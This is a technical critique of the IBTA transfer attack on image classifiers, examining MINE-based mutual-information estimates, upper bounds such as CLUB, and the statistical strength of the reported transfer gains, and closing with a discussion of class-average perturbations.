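The bound needs no assumption about how the output depends on the image, and Y can be any label the attacker conditions on. By the data-processing inequality, the bound still holds if the attacker clips each noisy perturbation to the limit r. In the linear example, the perturbations for the two backgrounds are each 2.68 from their average. With τ = 1, the bound is 3.6 nats for that pair and zero for the fixed perturbation. The bound is loose, since the true information in the noisy pair is at most one bit, or 0.69 nats, but it ranks the two attacks correctly.

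An attack based on this bound would have to process many images together and learn the shared perturbation m at the same time. As the penalty weight rises, each μ(x) moves closer to m, until all images with the same label receive the same perturbation apart from the added noise.

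## Estimating the information between images and perturbations

To test whether the noise penalty in IBTA reduces the information that a perturbation carries about its image, Qi and colleagues ran attacks with and without the penalty and used MINE to estimate I(E;X|Yₐ) for each set of perturbations. They reported lower estimates with the penalty. The strength of this evidence depends on how large the true values could be and whether MINE can track changes in them.

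### Attacks that leave nothing to chance

I-FGSM and MI-FGSM involve no randomness. Anyone who runs them twice on the same image with the same surrogate gets the same perturbation, so no uncertainty about E remains once the image is known, and H(E|X) = 0. If the perturbation has a finite number of possible values, then

I(E;X) = H(E) − H(E|X) = H(E).

The information between images and perturbations equals the entropy of the perturbation. Among images with the same label, it equals the entropy of the perturbation given that label.

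The entropy of the perturbation can be very large. In Qi and colleagues' measurement, each step changes a pixel value by 2 levels, and the total change is at most 16. Each entry of the perturbation is therefore one of the 17 even numbers from −16 to 16 and carries at most log₂ 17 ≈ 4.09 bits. An image has 150,528 values, so the maximum is about 615,000 bits, or 426,000 nats. The actual entropy must be lower, because the changes to different pixels are not independent and some values are more likely than others, but even a hundredth of the maximum would be more than 6,000 bits.

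If the perturbation can vary continuously with a continuous image, the information between them is usually infinite. Suppose X is uniform between 0 and 1 and E equals X. Rounded to one decimal place, E gives 3.3 bits about X, and each further place adds another 3.3. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, show that the mutual information of continuous variables is the upper limit of what such rounding yields, so here it is infinite. The KL divergence between the joint distribution and the distribution for independent variables is also infinite, because the joint distribution puts all its probability on the curve ε = μ(x), where μ is the attack, and the other distribution gives that curve zero probability.

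Neither value reflects how strongly the perturbation depends on the image. If an attack adds a fixed pattern plus one thousandth of the image, its perturbations are nearly identical, but they also carry infinite information about a continuous image. Adding random noise to the perturbation makes the information finite, but the result then depends largely on the amount of noise. If X and N are independent standard normal variables and E = X + τN, the information between X and E is ½ ln(1 + 1/τ²), which is 0.35 nats at τ = 1, 2.3 at τ = 0.1 and 4.6 at τ = 0.01.

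### How MINE works

Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation*, built MINE on a lower bound due to Donsker and Varadhan. Let T be any function that gives a score to a pair (x, ε). Then

I(E;X) ≥ (average of T over matched pairs) − ln(average of eᵀ over mismatched pairs).

A matched pair consists of an image x and the perturbation ε that the attacker made for it, while a mismatched pair combines an image and a perturbation drawn separately. The two sides are equal when T is the logarithm of the ratio between the pair's frequency among matched pairs and its frequency among mismatched pairs. Adding a constant to T leaves both sides unchanged.

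To prove the bound, we multiply the distribution of mismatched pairs by eᵀ and rescale it so that the probabilities add up to 1. The gap between the two sides of the bound is the KL divergence of the matched distribution from this new one, and a KL divergence is never negative.

For example, light and label shared 0.189 bits (0.131 nats) of information in the photographs of dogs and cats. Bright dogs and dim cats made up three quarters of the photographs, but would make up only half if light and label were paired at random. If T gives these two combinations a score of t and the other two a score of 0, the bound is ¾t − ln(½eᵗ + ½).

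| Score t for the common combinations | Lower bound, in nats |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1.10 (the best choice, ln 3) | 0.131 |
| 2 | 0.066 |
| 3 | −0.105 |

If T overstates the difference between matched and mismatched pairs, the bound is poor and can be negative. No choice of T gives a bound above 0.131 if the averages are exact.

MINE uses a neural network, usually called the critic, as T. Applied to perturbations, it works as follows:

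1. Attack every image and store it with its perturbation.
2. Draw a batch of matched pairs.
3. Shuffle the perturbations within the batch to get mismatched pairs.
4. Compute the critic's score for every pair, and from the scores the right-hand side of the bound.
5. Adjust the critic's weights to raise that value.
6. Return to step 2 until the value stops rising, and report it as the estimate.

The gradient in step 5 is biased because the logarithm of an average over a small batch differs systematically from the logarithm of the true average. Belghazi and colleagues reduce the bias with a running average over past batches.

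When the quantity of interest is conditional on a label, perturbations must be shuffled only among images with the same label. An image determines its correct label Y, so I(E;X) = I(E;Y) + I(E;X|Y). Shuffling across ten equally common classes would therefore include the unwanted term I(E;Y) in the penalty, which could add as much as ln 10 ≈ 2.3 nats.

The bound also assumes exact averages. With a finite set of images, a large critic can memorise which perturbation belongs to which image, and the reported value may then exceed the true information. *Data-Efficient Mutual Information Neural Estimator* (2019) proposes training the critic on one part of the data and computing the bound on another.

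### How many images the estimate needs

Qi and colleagues cite a theorem by Belghazi and colleagues as assurance that the estimate approaches the true information from below as the number of samples grows. The theorem states that the estimate is within ξ of the best value the critic could reach, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of samples n satisfies

n ≥ 2M² · [ d ln(16KL√d / ξ) + 2dM + ln(2/δ) ] / ξ².

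Here d is the number of weights in the critic, K limits the length of the weight vector, L limits how fast the critic's output changes with its weights, and M limits the size of the output.

A critic with a million weights is modest for this purpose, since a fully connected layer that links an image and its perturbation to just four units has 1.2 million. With M = 2, K = L = 1 and ξ = 0.1, the logarithm for the million-weight critic is ln(160,000) ≈ 12, so the bracket is about 12 million plus 4 million, and δ hardly matters. Multiplying by 2M² = 8 and dividing by ξ² = 0.01 gives 1.3 × 10¹⁰ samples. *Data-Efficient Mutual Information Neural Estimator* applies the same formula to a critic of only 10,000 weights, with M = 1 and K = 0.1, and gets 18,756,256 samples.

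ImageNet has at most about 1,300 training images per class, so ten classes have roughly 13,000, a million times fewer than the formula gives. This doesn't prove the estimate wrong, because the theorem gives a sufficient sample size, not a necessary one. A critic may do well with far less data than the worst case requires.

But the theorem is flawed. McAllester and Stratos found that its proof uses the range of T in Hoeffding's inequality, where it needs the range of eᵀ. The inequality uses a variable's range to limit how far a sample average strays from the true one. With the error corrected, the required sample size grows exponentially with M, so even 1.3 × 10¹⁰ samples come with no proven guarantee.

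The theorem also compares the estimate with the best value the critic could reach, which may be far below the true information. *Neural Estimation of Statistical Divergences* (2021) provides error bounds that include this gap. The limit M alone can make the gap very large. Neither term of the bound can contribute more than M, so a critic whose scores stay between −2 and 2 cannot give an estimate above 4 nats, whether the perturbation carries 5 nats or 400,000. Raising M raises this cap, but the number of samples needed grows exponentially with M.

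### The logarithmic limit

Replacing MINE with a better lower bound would not solve the problem. McAllester and Stratos prove a limit that applies to every method. Suppose a procedure takes N samples and returns a number that, whatever the distribution, is below the true mutual information with probability at least 0.99. Then for N of at least 50, with probability at least 0.96, that number is no larger than

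2 ln N + 5 nats.

For 13,000 images the limit is 24 nats. To certify 100 nats, a procedure would need more than 4 × 10²⁰ samples.

The reason is easiest to see in the Donsker–Varadhan bound, which contains the average of eᵀ over mismatched pairs. A rare pair with a very high score can dominate that average. If such pairs make up one in N of the distribution, a sample of N will miss them all at least a quarter of the time. A bound that must hold with high confidence has to allow for pairs missing from the sample, which limits it to about ln N, or 9.5 nats for 13,000 images. The general proof constructs an alternative distribution with little information that cannot be reliably distinguished from the real one using a sample of this size.

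The limit applies to guarantees that hold for any distribution. An estimator that relies on assumptions or has no guarantee can produce a larger estimate, which may be correct. McAllester and Stratos tested several estimators on pairs of 128-dimensional normal variables, whose true mutual information can be calculated with a formula. They trained each estimator for 3,000 steps on batches of 128 pairs and chose its settings using the true value.

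| True information, in nats | MINE | Contrastive predictive coding | Difference of entropies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.13 | 2.57 | 2.73 | 4.19 |
| 18.41 | 9.38 | 4.82 | 18.38 |
| 106.29 | 34.56 | 4.85 | 104.18 |

Contrastive predictive coding is another lower bound, and it cannot exceed the logarithm of the batch size, here 4.85. MINE found about 60% of the information in the easiest case and a third in the hardest. McAllester and Stratos add that even these figures overstate its performance, because it was numerically unstable when the information was large. The last column shows their own method, which fits one probability model to a variable alone and another to the same variable given its partner, then subtracts the second estimated entropy from the first. The resulting estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound. The method did well here even with a model of the wrong shape, but photographs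 and perturbations are much harder to model than normally distributed variables.

*Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (Robertson and Koyejo, 2025) extended the limit to other measures of dependence and found that it varies greatly between them. One measure is based on total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the joint probabilities and what they would be if the variables were independent. The limit for this measure is so close to the maximum value of 1 that it hardly restricts anything. A classifier trained to tell matched pairs from shuffled ones can be used to estimate the measure. The share of matched pairs it recognises plus the share of shuffled pairs it recognises, minus 1, is a lower bound.

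Robertson and Koyejo developed the method to evaluate text written by language models. It could establish that perturbations depend on the image to some degree, but it would hardly distinguish a strong dependence from a stronger one. If an attack chooses among k equally likely patterns based on the image, the measure equals 1 − 1/k. This is 0.5 for two patterns and 0.999 for 1,024, so any attack that tailors its perturbation to each image would score almost 1.

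### Variance and consistency

Even a perfectly trained critic gives noisy estimates. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, prove that when n is large, the variance of MINE's estimate with the best possible critic is at least about

(e^I − 1) / n,

where I is the true information in nats. To keep the standard deviation down to 0.1 nats, one needs about 15,000 samples if the true information is 5 nats, 2.2 million if it is 10 and 49 billion if it is 20. A less accurate critic can have a smaller variance, but then the bound is looser and the estimate more biased. Song and Ermon propose SMILE, a variant of MINE that clips extreme scores before averaging eᵀ, which makes the same trade deliberately.

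A biased estimator could still be useful for comparing two attacks if its errors were consistent. For example, one that always gave a third of the true value would rank the attacks correctly. Song and Ermon therefore tested whether estimators behave as mutual information should, using images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. In each test, one variable was an image and the other was the same image with its lower rows masked.

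MINE passed the simplest checks. Its estimate was zero when every row was masked, and it did not fall as more rows became visible. In the next test, the critic received two copies of the image, together with the visible rows and a second copy of them with three fewer rows visible. That second copy adds no information, so the estimate should not change, but MINE's estimate changed on MNIST. Song and Ermon suspect numerical instability.

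The last test used two unrelated images, each paired with its own visible rows, which should double the information. MINE and the other estimators that rely on a critic failed this test unless very few rows were visible. With many rows visible, the ratio of the estimate for two images to the estimate for one moved towards 1. Song and Ermon conclude that optimising such estimates does not necessarily optimise mutual information.

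The additivity failure matters most for IBTA. An ordinary attack may leave thousands of bits about the image in its perturbation. When information was plentiful, MINE's estimate hardly changed after the information doubled, so it could also miss a halving. The estimate might also change because one set of pairs is easier for the critic to learn than another.

### Upper bounds

Showing that a constraint has made perturbations less informative ideally requires a lower bound on the information for the ordinary attack that is higher than an upper bound for the constrained attack. Two lower bounds cannot show this, because the constrained attack's true information may be far above its bound. An attack that minimises the information directly also needs an upper bound.

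Cheng and colleagues review the available upper bounds, most of which require the conditional distribution p(ε|x). An attacker knows this distribution, since it describes their own attack. The bound of Alemi and colleagues, applied in the previous section to perturbations with added noise, is the average of

log [ p(ε|x) / r(ε) ],

where r is any reference distribution over perturbations. It exceeds the true information by exactly D(p(ε)‖r(ε)), so it is tight when r matches how perturbations are really distributed.

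For a deterministic attack with discrete perturbations, p(ε|x) is 1 for the perturbation that the attack produces. The bound then reduces to the average of −log r(ε), the number of bits needed to store a perturbation using a compression scheme based on r. One could train a generative model on perturbations and measure how well it compresses new ones. The result would also be an upper bound for an attack with random steps, because the information between an image and a perturbation can't exceed the perturbation's entropy. McAllester and Stratos show that the error in such an average shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, even when the entropy is large, provided the model doesn't give any outcome too small a probability. The bound might still be loose if the model compresses perturbations poorly.

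CLUB, the bound that Cheng and colleagues propose, also evaluates log p(ε|x′) for mismatched pairs. Under a deterministic attack, this is the logarithm of zero whenever the two images receive different perturbations, so the bound is infinite, which is valid but useless. Adding Gaussian noise to the perturbation makes the bound finite. For noise of standard deviation τ, CLUB equals the average of ‖μ(x) − μ(x′)‖² / (2τ²) over independent pairs of images. This is exactly twice the bound of Alemi and colleagues when r is a Gaussian with the same noise level centred on the mean perturbation. In the linear example with two backgrounds, CLUB therefore gives 7.2 nats, compared with 3.6 for the older bound.

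Cheng and colleagues found the opposite ranking in their simulations, where CLUB was among the most accurate estimators and the older bound was by far the most biased. The choice of reference distribution, r, explains much of this difference. They criticise the usual practice of fixing r as a standard normal distribution, which may be nothing like the data. An attacker who can compute the mean perturbation can use a better reference.

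If p(ε|x) is unknown, one can train a network to approximate it. If the approximation is poor, CLUB can fall below the true mutual information and is then no longer an upper bound.

Cheng and colleagues also compared the bounds as penalties in training. In an information-bottleneck classifier for MNIST digits, the error rate was 1.17% with MINE, 1.13% with Alemi and colleagues' bound and 1.06% with the best version of CLUB. Another experiment trained a network to classify digits in an unfamiliar style, with a penalty that separated style from content. Accuracy on one such task was 88.4% with MINE, 76.4% with Alemi and colleagues' bound and 93.7% with CLUB. Another upper bound, which estimates r from the other samples in the batch, was so unstable that training failed on some tasks. A loose or unstable upper bound can therefore do worse than a lower bound, even though minimising information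 calls for an upper bound. These experiments measured accuracy, so they are only indirect evidence of how much information each penalty removed.

### What Qi and colleagues measured

Qi and colleagues chose ten ImageNet classes at random, attacked the training images with a ResNet-50 as surrogate and trained a MINE critic on the results. They ran three base attacks for 20 steps each, with and without IBTA and in targeted and untargeted form: MIM, the momentum attack; DIM, which randomly resizes the image at each step; and TIM, which smooths the gradient to make the attack less sensitive to small shifts. They report that IBTA reduced the estimated information, and show the values in a chart. They do not state the number of images, the size of the critic, how they shuffled the pairs or whether they used separate images to compute the final estimate.

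Three details of the published method correct the earlier outline and affect this measurement. In an untargeted attack, Yₐ is the image's correct label, not a wrong one, so the measurement captures dependence on the image beyond its true class. Qi and colleagues draw the noise once per image and reuse it at every step. Their full loss also repeats both terms with the image and its noisy copy swapped, and weights the repeated terms by γ, so the attack is also optimized to fool the surrogate on the noisy copy.

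The weights in the measurement were not those of the transfer experiments. Qi and colleagues set λ, the weight of the KL divergence, to 0.01 when they measured information and to 0.1 when they compared transfer rates. With γ = 0.1 in both cases, the terms of the loss have these weights:

| Term | Information measurement | Transfer experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Attack loss on the image | 1 | 1 |
| Attack loss on the noisy copy | 0.1 | 0.1 |
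| KL divergence, image to noisy copy | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| KL divergence, noisy copy to image | 0.001 | 0.01 |

The measured perturbations therefore came from a different attack than the one tested for transfer. A stronger penalty might reduce the information further, but Qi and colleagues report no measurement at λ = 0.1. In the attack they measured, the attack loss on the noisy copy had ten times the weight of the larger KL term. The gradients also differ in size, so the weights alone do not determine which term has more influence. Still, the lower estimate could come from attacking two versions of the image at once, which is more like the noise averaging of Wu and colleagues than an information constraint.

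Randomness is another possible explanation. MIM without IBTA is deterministic, so all the entropy of its perturbations counts as information about the image. IBTA adds random noise, so the perturbation varies somewhat even for a fixed image. If the noise made 1% of a perturbation's entries land on one of two levels at random, while the overall entropy stayed the same, the information would fall by about 1,500 bits, even if the attack relied on the same features.

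A lower MINE value shows that a particular critic, after a particular amount of training, was worse at distinguishing matched pairs from shuffled ones. One natural reason is that the perturbations depend less on the image, as Qi and colleagues expected. The critic might also have trained less well on that set, or the remaining dependence might take a form it could not detect. The estimate does not put an upper limit on the information left in the perturbations, nor does it show whether that information concerns class features or incidental detail.

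A more informative experiment would use the same λ as the transfer tests, train several critics on each set of perturbations and compute the estimates on held-out images. It would also include an attack that keeps the noisy copy but sets λ to zero. If the estimate fell just as far for that attack, the KL term could not be the cause.

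## Transfer rates with and without the information constraint

The MINE measurements leave it uncertain whether IBTA makes a perturbation depend less on its image, but the attack could still transfer better. Qi and colleagues tested this by attacking images from ten ImageNet classes with established methods such as MIM and DIM, then repeating the attacks with the information constraint added. They used ResNet-50, VGG19 and Inception-v3 in turn as the surrogate. The table gives four of the results, averaged over the target models.

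| Surrogate | Attack | Without IBTA | With IBTA | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | MIM, untargeted, 20 steps | 81.67% | 84.60% | 2.93 |
| ResNet-50 | DIM, targeted, 100 steps | 28.88% | 34.95% | 6.07 |
| Inception-v3 | Strongest untargeted baseline | 62.68% | 66.08% | 3.40 |
| Inception-v3 | Strongest targeted baseline | 4.30% | 4.73% | 0.43 |

DIM's gain is the largest among the targeted attacks from ResNet-50, at about a fifth more successes. In the two untargeted rows, failures fall by 16% for ResNet-50 and 9% for Inception-v3. For the targeted experiments, the published letter gives 20, 100 and 300 steps in the text but 20, 40 and 60 in a table caption. The step count for DIM above follows the text.

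The choice of surrogate matters more than the constraint. Success rates for targeted attacks from VGG19 stayed near or below 5%, so an attacker who switched from VGG19 to ResNet-50 would gain roughly four times as much as one who added IBTA to DIM. The comparison is rough because changing the surrogate also changes which models remain as targets, but it fits the earlier argument that transfer depends on what the two models have in common.

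The MIM baseline is also weaker than it could be, because Qi and colleagues set its decay factor to 0.1, whereas Dong and colleagues found that a value of 1 transferred best. At 0.1, the running total is almost entirely the latest gradient. With the scaled gradients +5, −2 and +4 from the earlier example, the total is 5, then −1.5, then 3.85, so the pixel value moves up, down and up, exactly as in I-FGSM. If IBTA helps by steadying the gradient, it may add less to an attack already steadied by momentum. Repeating the comparison with a decay factor of 1 would show how much of the 2.93 points remains.

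Even so, 81.67% is high for such a baseline. The momentum attack in Wang and colleagues' benchmark, also run from ResNet-50, averaged 33.1% over twelve targets. The two experiments use different images, targets and numbers of steps, so the gap is weak evidence about either attack. But with baselines this far apart, a three-point gain in one setting may not carry over to the other.

### Transformers and adversarially trained targets

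Qi and colleagues' targets include a vision transformer and adversarially trained networks. An average over all targets is hard to interpret because these two kinds depart from the surrogates in different ways. The vision transformer has a different design from all three surrogates, since it processes an image as a sequence of patches, while an adversarially trained network may share a surrogate's architecture and differ mainly in its training.

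The two kinds of target can also have very different error rates before any attack. In Wang and colleagues' tests, plain I-FGSM from ResNet-50 succeeded 7.5% of the time on a vision transformer but 39.7% of the time on an adversarially trained network. The second figure probably reflects ordinary errors more than transfer, since nearly all the weak attacks had success rates close to 40% on that network.

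Suppose a network already misclassifies 40% of the images, and an attack newly fools a tenth of the rest. Its reported success rate is then 40% + 0.1 × 60% = 46%. If a constraint doubles the share of newly fooled images to a fifth, the rate rises to 52%, and a doubling looks like a modest improvement. A target with no initial errors would go from 10% to 20%. The average of the two targets would rise from 28% to 36%, which describes neither. (This assumes that the perturbation never corrects an image the network had wrong.)

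Separate rates would also help test the shared-feature argument. A gain on the vision transformer would be stronger evidence that the constraint removes features specific to convolutional networks, because the transformer is less likely to have them. A gain on adversarially trained targets would suggest that the perturbation relies more on robust features. For those targets, readers need the rates both on unperturbed images and under attack to tell how much the attack contributed.

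### How much of a gain could be chance

The untargeted rates on individual targets come in steps of 0.2 points, which suggests 500 images, since one image in 500 is 0.2%. For a success rate p on n independent images, the standard error is

√( p(1 − p) / n ).

A transfer rate of 80% measured on 500 images has a standard error of 1.8 points. If the two attacks had used separate sets of 500 images, the standard error of the difference between their rates would be about 2.5 points, and a gain of 3 points on one target could easily be due to chance.

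However, both attacks used the same images, which a paired test takes into account. Images on which both attacks succeed or both fail don't show which attack is better, so McNemar's test uses only the images on which exactly one succeeds. It tests whether the split between the two attacks is more uneven than would be expected from a fair coin. In both columns below, which use invented counts, the baseline succeeds on 400 of 500 images and IBTA on 415, a gain of 3 percentage points.

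| | Attacks that mostly agree | Attacks that often disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 395 | 345 |
| Only the baseline succeeds | 5 | 55 |
| Only IBTA succeeds | 20 | 70 |
| Neither succeeds | 80 | 30 |
| Standard error of the gain | 1.0 points | 2.2 points |
| Probability of so uneven a split by chance | 0.004 | 0.21 |

The three-point gain is convincing in the first column but weak evidence in the second, and success rates alone cannot show which case applies. A net gain of 15 images is significant at the usual 5% level only if the attacks disagree on at most about 58 images. The first column is perhaps more realistic, because IBTA starts from the same image as the baseline and follows a similar gradient, but confirming this would require the results for each image.

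Averaging over targets reduces the uncertainty further, by an amount that is hard to guess. If success on one target were unrelated to success on another, the standard error of an average over six targets would be about 2.4 times smaller than that of a single rate. The reduction is smaller if, as the shared-feature explanation predicts, an image that fools one target tends to fool the others. An analyst can allow for this by repeatedly drawing 500 images at random with replacement, keeping all the results for each image together, and recomputing the average gain each time.

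The experiment used only ten of ImageNet's thousand classes, which also makes its estimate of the gain less certain for ImageNet as a whole than for those ten. If the gain varied between classes with a standard deviation of 5 points, the average over ten randomly chosen classes would have a standard error of 1.6 points, no matter how many images were tested per class.

For the targeted attacks from ResNet-50, the rates are consistent with 4,500 attempts per target model, or 500 images each aimed at the other nine classes. These attempts are not independent, since some images are probably easier to disguise as any other class. In the most pessimistic case, all nine attempts on an image succeed or fail together, every target model gives the same result, and the results of the two attacks are unrelated. The standard error of DIM's gain would then be about 2.9 points, and the observed gain of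 6.07 points is still about twice that. Chance in the choice of images is therefore unlikely to explain this gain, although picking the largest of several gains tends to exaggerate it.

If the targeted rates from Inception-v3 were also measured over 4,500 attempts, the gain of 0.43 points is only about 19 extra successes per target. That is roughly one standard error for a single target, even if every attempt were independent.

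IBTA improved transfer rates with more than one base attack and more than one surrogate, which makes chance a less plausible explanation for its gains overall. These results are weaker evidence than separate experiments would be, because they all use the same images and an unusual sample would affect them all. IBTA also draws random noise for each image, so several runs with new noise would be needed to measure how much its rates vary.

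### Two gradients for every step

Because of the noisy copy, twenty steps of IBTA take about as much computation as forty steps of the attack it is built on, so comparing the two at an equal number of steps favours IBTA.

The extra seconds hardly matter to someone preparing a few images offline, but the extra computation complicates the explanation, because a second gradient per step could improve almost any attack. The simplest correction is to compare IBTA at 20 steps with the baseline at 40, which is possible because Qi and colleagues ran untargeted attacks for 20, 40 and 60 steps. For targeted attacks, IBTA at 100 steps requires about 200 gradient evaluations, which falls between the baseline's runs of 100 and 300 steps.

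Giving the baseline more steps may be a poor use of the extra computation, though, if they overfit the surrogate, as Dong and colleagues suspected of the plain iterative attack. If a baseline hardly improves between 20 and 40 steps, or gets worse, IBTA could beat it with equal computation merely because the baseline's last 20 steps didn't help. A more demanding comparison would use the extra computation within each step of the baseline, averaging the gradient over two noisy copies of the image.

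Other researchers do compare attacks by the amount of computation they use. Liu, Guo and Gao (2026), in *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks*, match attacks on the number of backward passes, which compute gradients. Comparing by number of steps can mislead for their own method, BMAT, because it first learns a good starting perturbation while slightly adjusting the surrogate's weights, and only then runs an ordinary iterative attack. Counting only the final attack's steps would leave out the computation used to find the starting perturbation. Adjusting the weights adds no backward passes, because one pass can supply gradients for both the pixels and the weights.

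### The missing run without the KL term

IBTA adds an attack on the noisy copy, weighted by γ, and the KL penalty, weighted by λ. Only the penalty relates to the information constraint. Qi and colleagues don't describe a run that keeps the noisy copy but sets λ to zero, so the improvement over the baseline could come from either part.

Four runs would separate them:

| Attack on the noisy copy (γ) | KL penalty (λ) | Resulting attack |
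|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | The baseline |
| 0.1 | 0 | Attack on two versions of the image, with no information term |
| 0 | 0.1 | Baseline plus the KL penalty in one direction |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | Full IBTA |

The second row matters most. If that variant transferred as well as full IBTA, the information constraint would be unnecessary. If it transferred no better than the baseline, most of the improvement would come from the KL term, either alone or in combination with the noisy copy, and the third row would show which.

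The noisy copy probably improves transfer by itself. Wu and colleagues' noise averaging improved transfer without an information constraint. VMI-FGSM, which corrects the momentum attack with gradients from neighbouring points, averaged 48.8% over the twelve targets in Wang and colleagues' benchmark, compared with 33.1% for the momentum attack alone. It uses more neighbouring points than IBTA and gives them more influence, so its 15.7-point gain is not an estimate of the effect of one copy at a weight of 0.1. But IBTA's gain in the untargeted tests is only about three points, and a small effect from the noisy copy would be enough to account for it.

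As with momentum, larger perturbations might explain IBTA's gain in transfer. IBTA reuses one draw of noise throughout an attack, and its penalty favours regions where the surrogate's output changes slowly. Either could steady the gradient and so enlarge the average perturbation within the same limit per pixel value. Reporting the average change per pixel value with and without IBTA would rule this explanation in or out without new experiments.

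### When a heavier penalty lowers transfer

Qi and colleagues found that a larger λ often lowered transfer in untargeted attacks. The opposite would be expected if raising λ reduces dependence on the image and less dependence improves transfer.

Their argument allows for this, because they claim a benefit only "under equivalent attack performance constraints". Too heavy a penalty weakens the attack, and the perturbation transfers badly because it barely fools the surrogate. This explanation is reasonable, but success rates on the surrogate are a poor way to test it. Dong and colleagues' momentum attack fooled its surrogate every time, and when the success rate is already 100%, weakening the attack may not lower it. The surrogate's loss or margin on the perturbed images would be a more sensitive measure.

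The earlier two-class approximation of the KL term shows that the penalty can indeed work against the attack. Let p be the surrogate's probability for the correct class and m its margin, with p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ). An untargeted attack minimises ln p, which rises with m at the rate 1 − p. For weak noise the KL penalty is about c · p(1 − p), where

c = λσ²‖v‖² / 2

and v, the gradient of the difference between the class scores, is taken as constant. Leaving out the terms with weight γ, the total loss rises with the margin at the rate

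(1 − p) · [ 1 − c · p(2p − 1) ].

The attack lowers the margin only while this rate is positive. At the start, p is usually close to 1, so the bracket is close to 1 − c. When c is above 1, a step on a confidently classified image makes the surrogate more confident in the correct label. At c = 2, this happens to every image with p above 0.81.

A targeted attack tolerates far more. It minimises −ln(1 − p), and the corresponding rate is

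p · [ 1 − c · (1 − p)(2p − 1) ].

The product (1 − p)(2p − 1) has a maximum of 1/8, at p = 0.75, so the attack keeps its direction for any c below 8. The difference comes from the attack losses. When the surrogate is confident in the correct label, the gradient of the untargeted loss is so small that even a small penalty can outweigh it, while the gradient of the targeted loss is at its largest.

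The approximation thus supports the idea that a heavy penalty can weaken an untargeted attack, and it predicts that targeted attacks should withstand a larger λ. It is uncertain whether real attacks reach the critical value. For pixel values between 0 and 1, with σ = 0.1 and λ = 0.1 as in the transfer experiments, c reaches 1 when the length of v is about 45. At λ = 1, a length of about 14 is enough. Noise with σ = 0.1 also makes the approximation less reliable, as the earlier analysis of the KL term showed.

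The same calculation shows that, below the critical value, the penalty only rescales the gradient of this simple surrogate by a positive factor, so a gradient-sign attack would change every pixel exactly as in the baseline. A penalty on a two-class surrogate with linear scores therefore either has no effect or pushes the perturbation in the wrong direction. Any real benefit must come from what the approximation omits, namely the variation of v in a deep network and, with a thousand classes, changes in which wrong labels gain probability. Both are effects on the local stability of the output, and neither requires the perturbation to depend less on its image.

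Qi and colleagues' explanation would be supported if transfer fell with λ only when the surrogate's margin became less negative. To test this, an experimenter could run the attack at each value of λ until it reached the same average margin on the surrogate, then compare transfer rates. If a heavier penalty still lowered the transfer rate, a weaker attack could not be the reason, and the prediction that more constraint means more transfer would be doubtful. The experiment would also need an independent estimate of the information in the perturbations, since a larger λ does not guarantee less of it.

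The choice of λ can also inflate a reported gain. If five settings were equally good and each measured rate had an independent standard error of 1 point, the highest measured rate would overstate the true rate by about 1.2 points. This matters little for DIM's gain of 6.07 points but much more for a gain of 3 points. Choosing λ on one set of images and targets and reporting the rate on another removes this bias.

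### Replications and later comparisons

No independent replication of IBTA appears to have been published, and two large comparisons from 2026 omit it. Wang and colleagues did not include it among the untargeted attacks they ran under common settings. This omission matters because they found that several newer attacks did worse than older ones under those settings. Liu and colleagues applied BMAT to more than a dozen attacks, including MIM, DIM and TIM, but not IBTA.

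The set-up used by Liu and colleagues or the one used by Wang and colleagues would suit a replication. Both use ResNet-50 as a surrogate, as Qi and colleagues did. Liu and colleagues test on four convolutional networks, three defences built from adversarially trained networks and three transformers, so a replication could report rates separately for each kind of target. Wang and colleagues use 1,000 images and have released their attacks as a common code library. In that library, the run with λ = 0 would differ from full IBTA only in the value of λ.

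## Perturbations that do not depend on the image

It is hard to measure how much an IBTA perturbation depends on its image. But if an attacker adds the same pattern to every image of a class, I(E;X|Y) is zero, and there is no need to estimate it. If Qi and colleagues are right that less dependence on the image improves transfer, such perturbations should transfer well.

### Shifting images between class averages

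Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, built such a perturbation without a surrogate or any gradients. For a task with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, they average the images of each class and take half the difference:

δ = ½ (average image of class +1 − average image of class −1).

They then move every image a fixed distance r towards the other class:

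ε = −r · y · δ/‖δ‖.

The perturbation depends only on the label. (Clipping pixels to the valid range brings back some dependence, because a white pixel cannot become lighter.)

They tried this on distinguishing handwritten 3s from 7s, with r = 4 and pixel values from 0 to 1. A perturbation of that length, spread evenly over the 784 pixels, changes each pixel by about 36 levels out of 255. Some of the images show a faint trace of the other digit, but the correct label stays obvious.

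| Classifier | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on shifted images | Alignment Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% | 0.55 |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% | 0.51 |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% | 0.68 |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% | 0.79 |

To explain when the shift transfers, Tramèr and colleagues write each classifier as w·φ(x) + b, where φ turns the image into features. In a neural network, φ is everything before the last layer. Let δ_φ be half the difference between the class averages in feature space, and let Δ be the cosine of the angle between δ_φ and the weights w. The change in features has a part along δ_φ and a sideways part of the same unit length:

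φ(x + ε) − φ(x) = α·δ_φ + β·δ_φ⊥.

Their theorem states that the shift fools the classifier on some images if Δ is much larger than the classifier's error rate and, on average,

−yα ≥ 1 + [(1 − Δ)/Δ] · |β|.

The shift must move the features about halfway to the other class's average, plus enough to offset any sideways movement that works against the attack.

The proof sets too low a limit on how much of the weight vector can point sideways. It uses a share 1 − Δ of the vector's length, but the geometry allows √(1 − Δ²). At Δ = 0.6, the correct limit is 0.8 instead of 0.4. For the quadratic classifier, this correction raises the factor in front of |β| from 0.96 to 1.69, which makes the condition stricter. Tramèr and colleagues concluded from their original condition that any accurate linear and quadratic classifiers for this task must share adversarial examples, and that claim would have to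 be rechecked against the stricter one. The accuracies in the table do not rely on the theorem.

The convolutional network has the highest alignment, yet the shift fools it least often. Its early layers do not preserve the direction of the shift, so it does not meet the theorem's condition even as printed. This suggests that fixed perturbations may work poorly on photographs, where most surrogates and many targets are convolutional.

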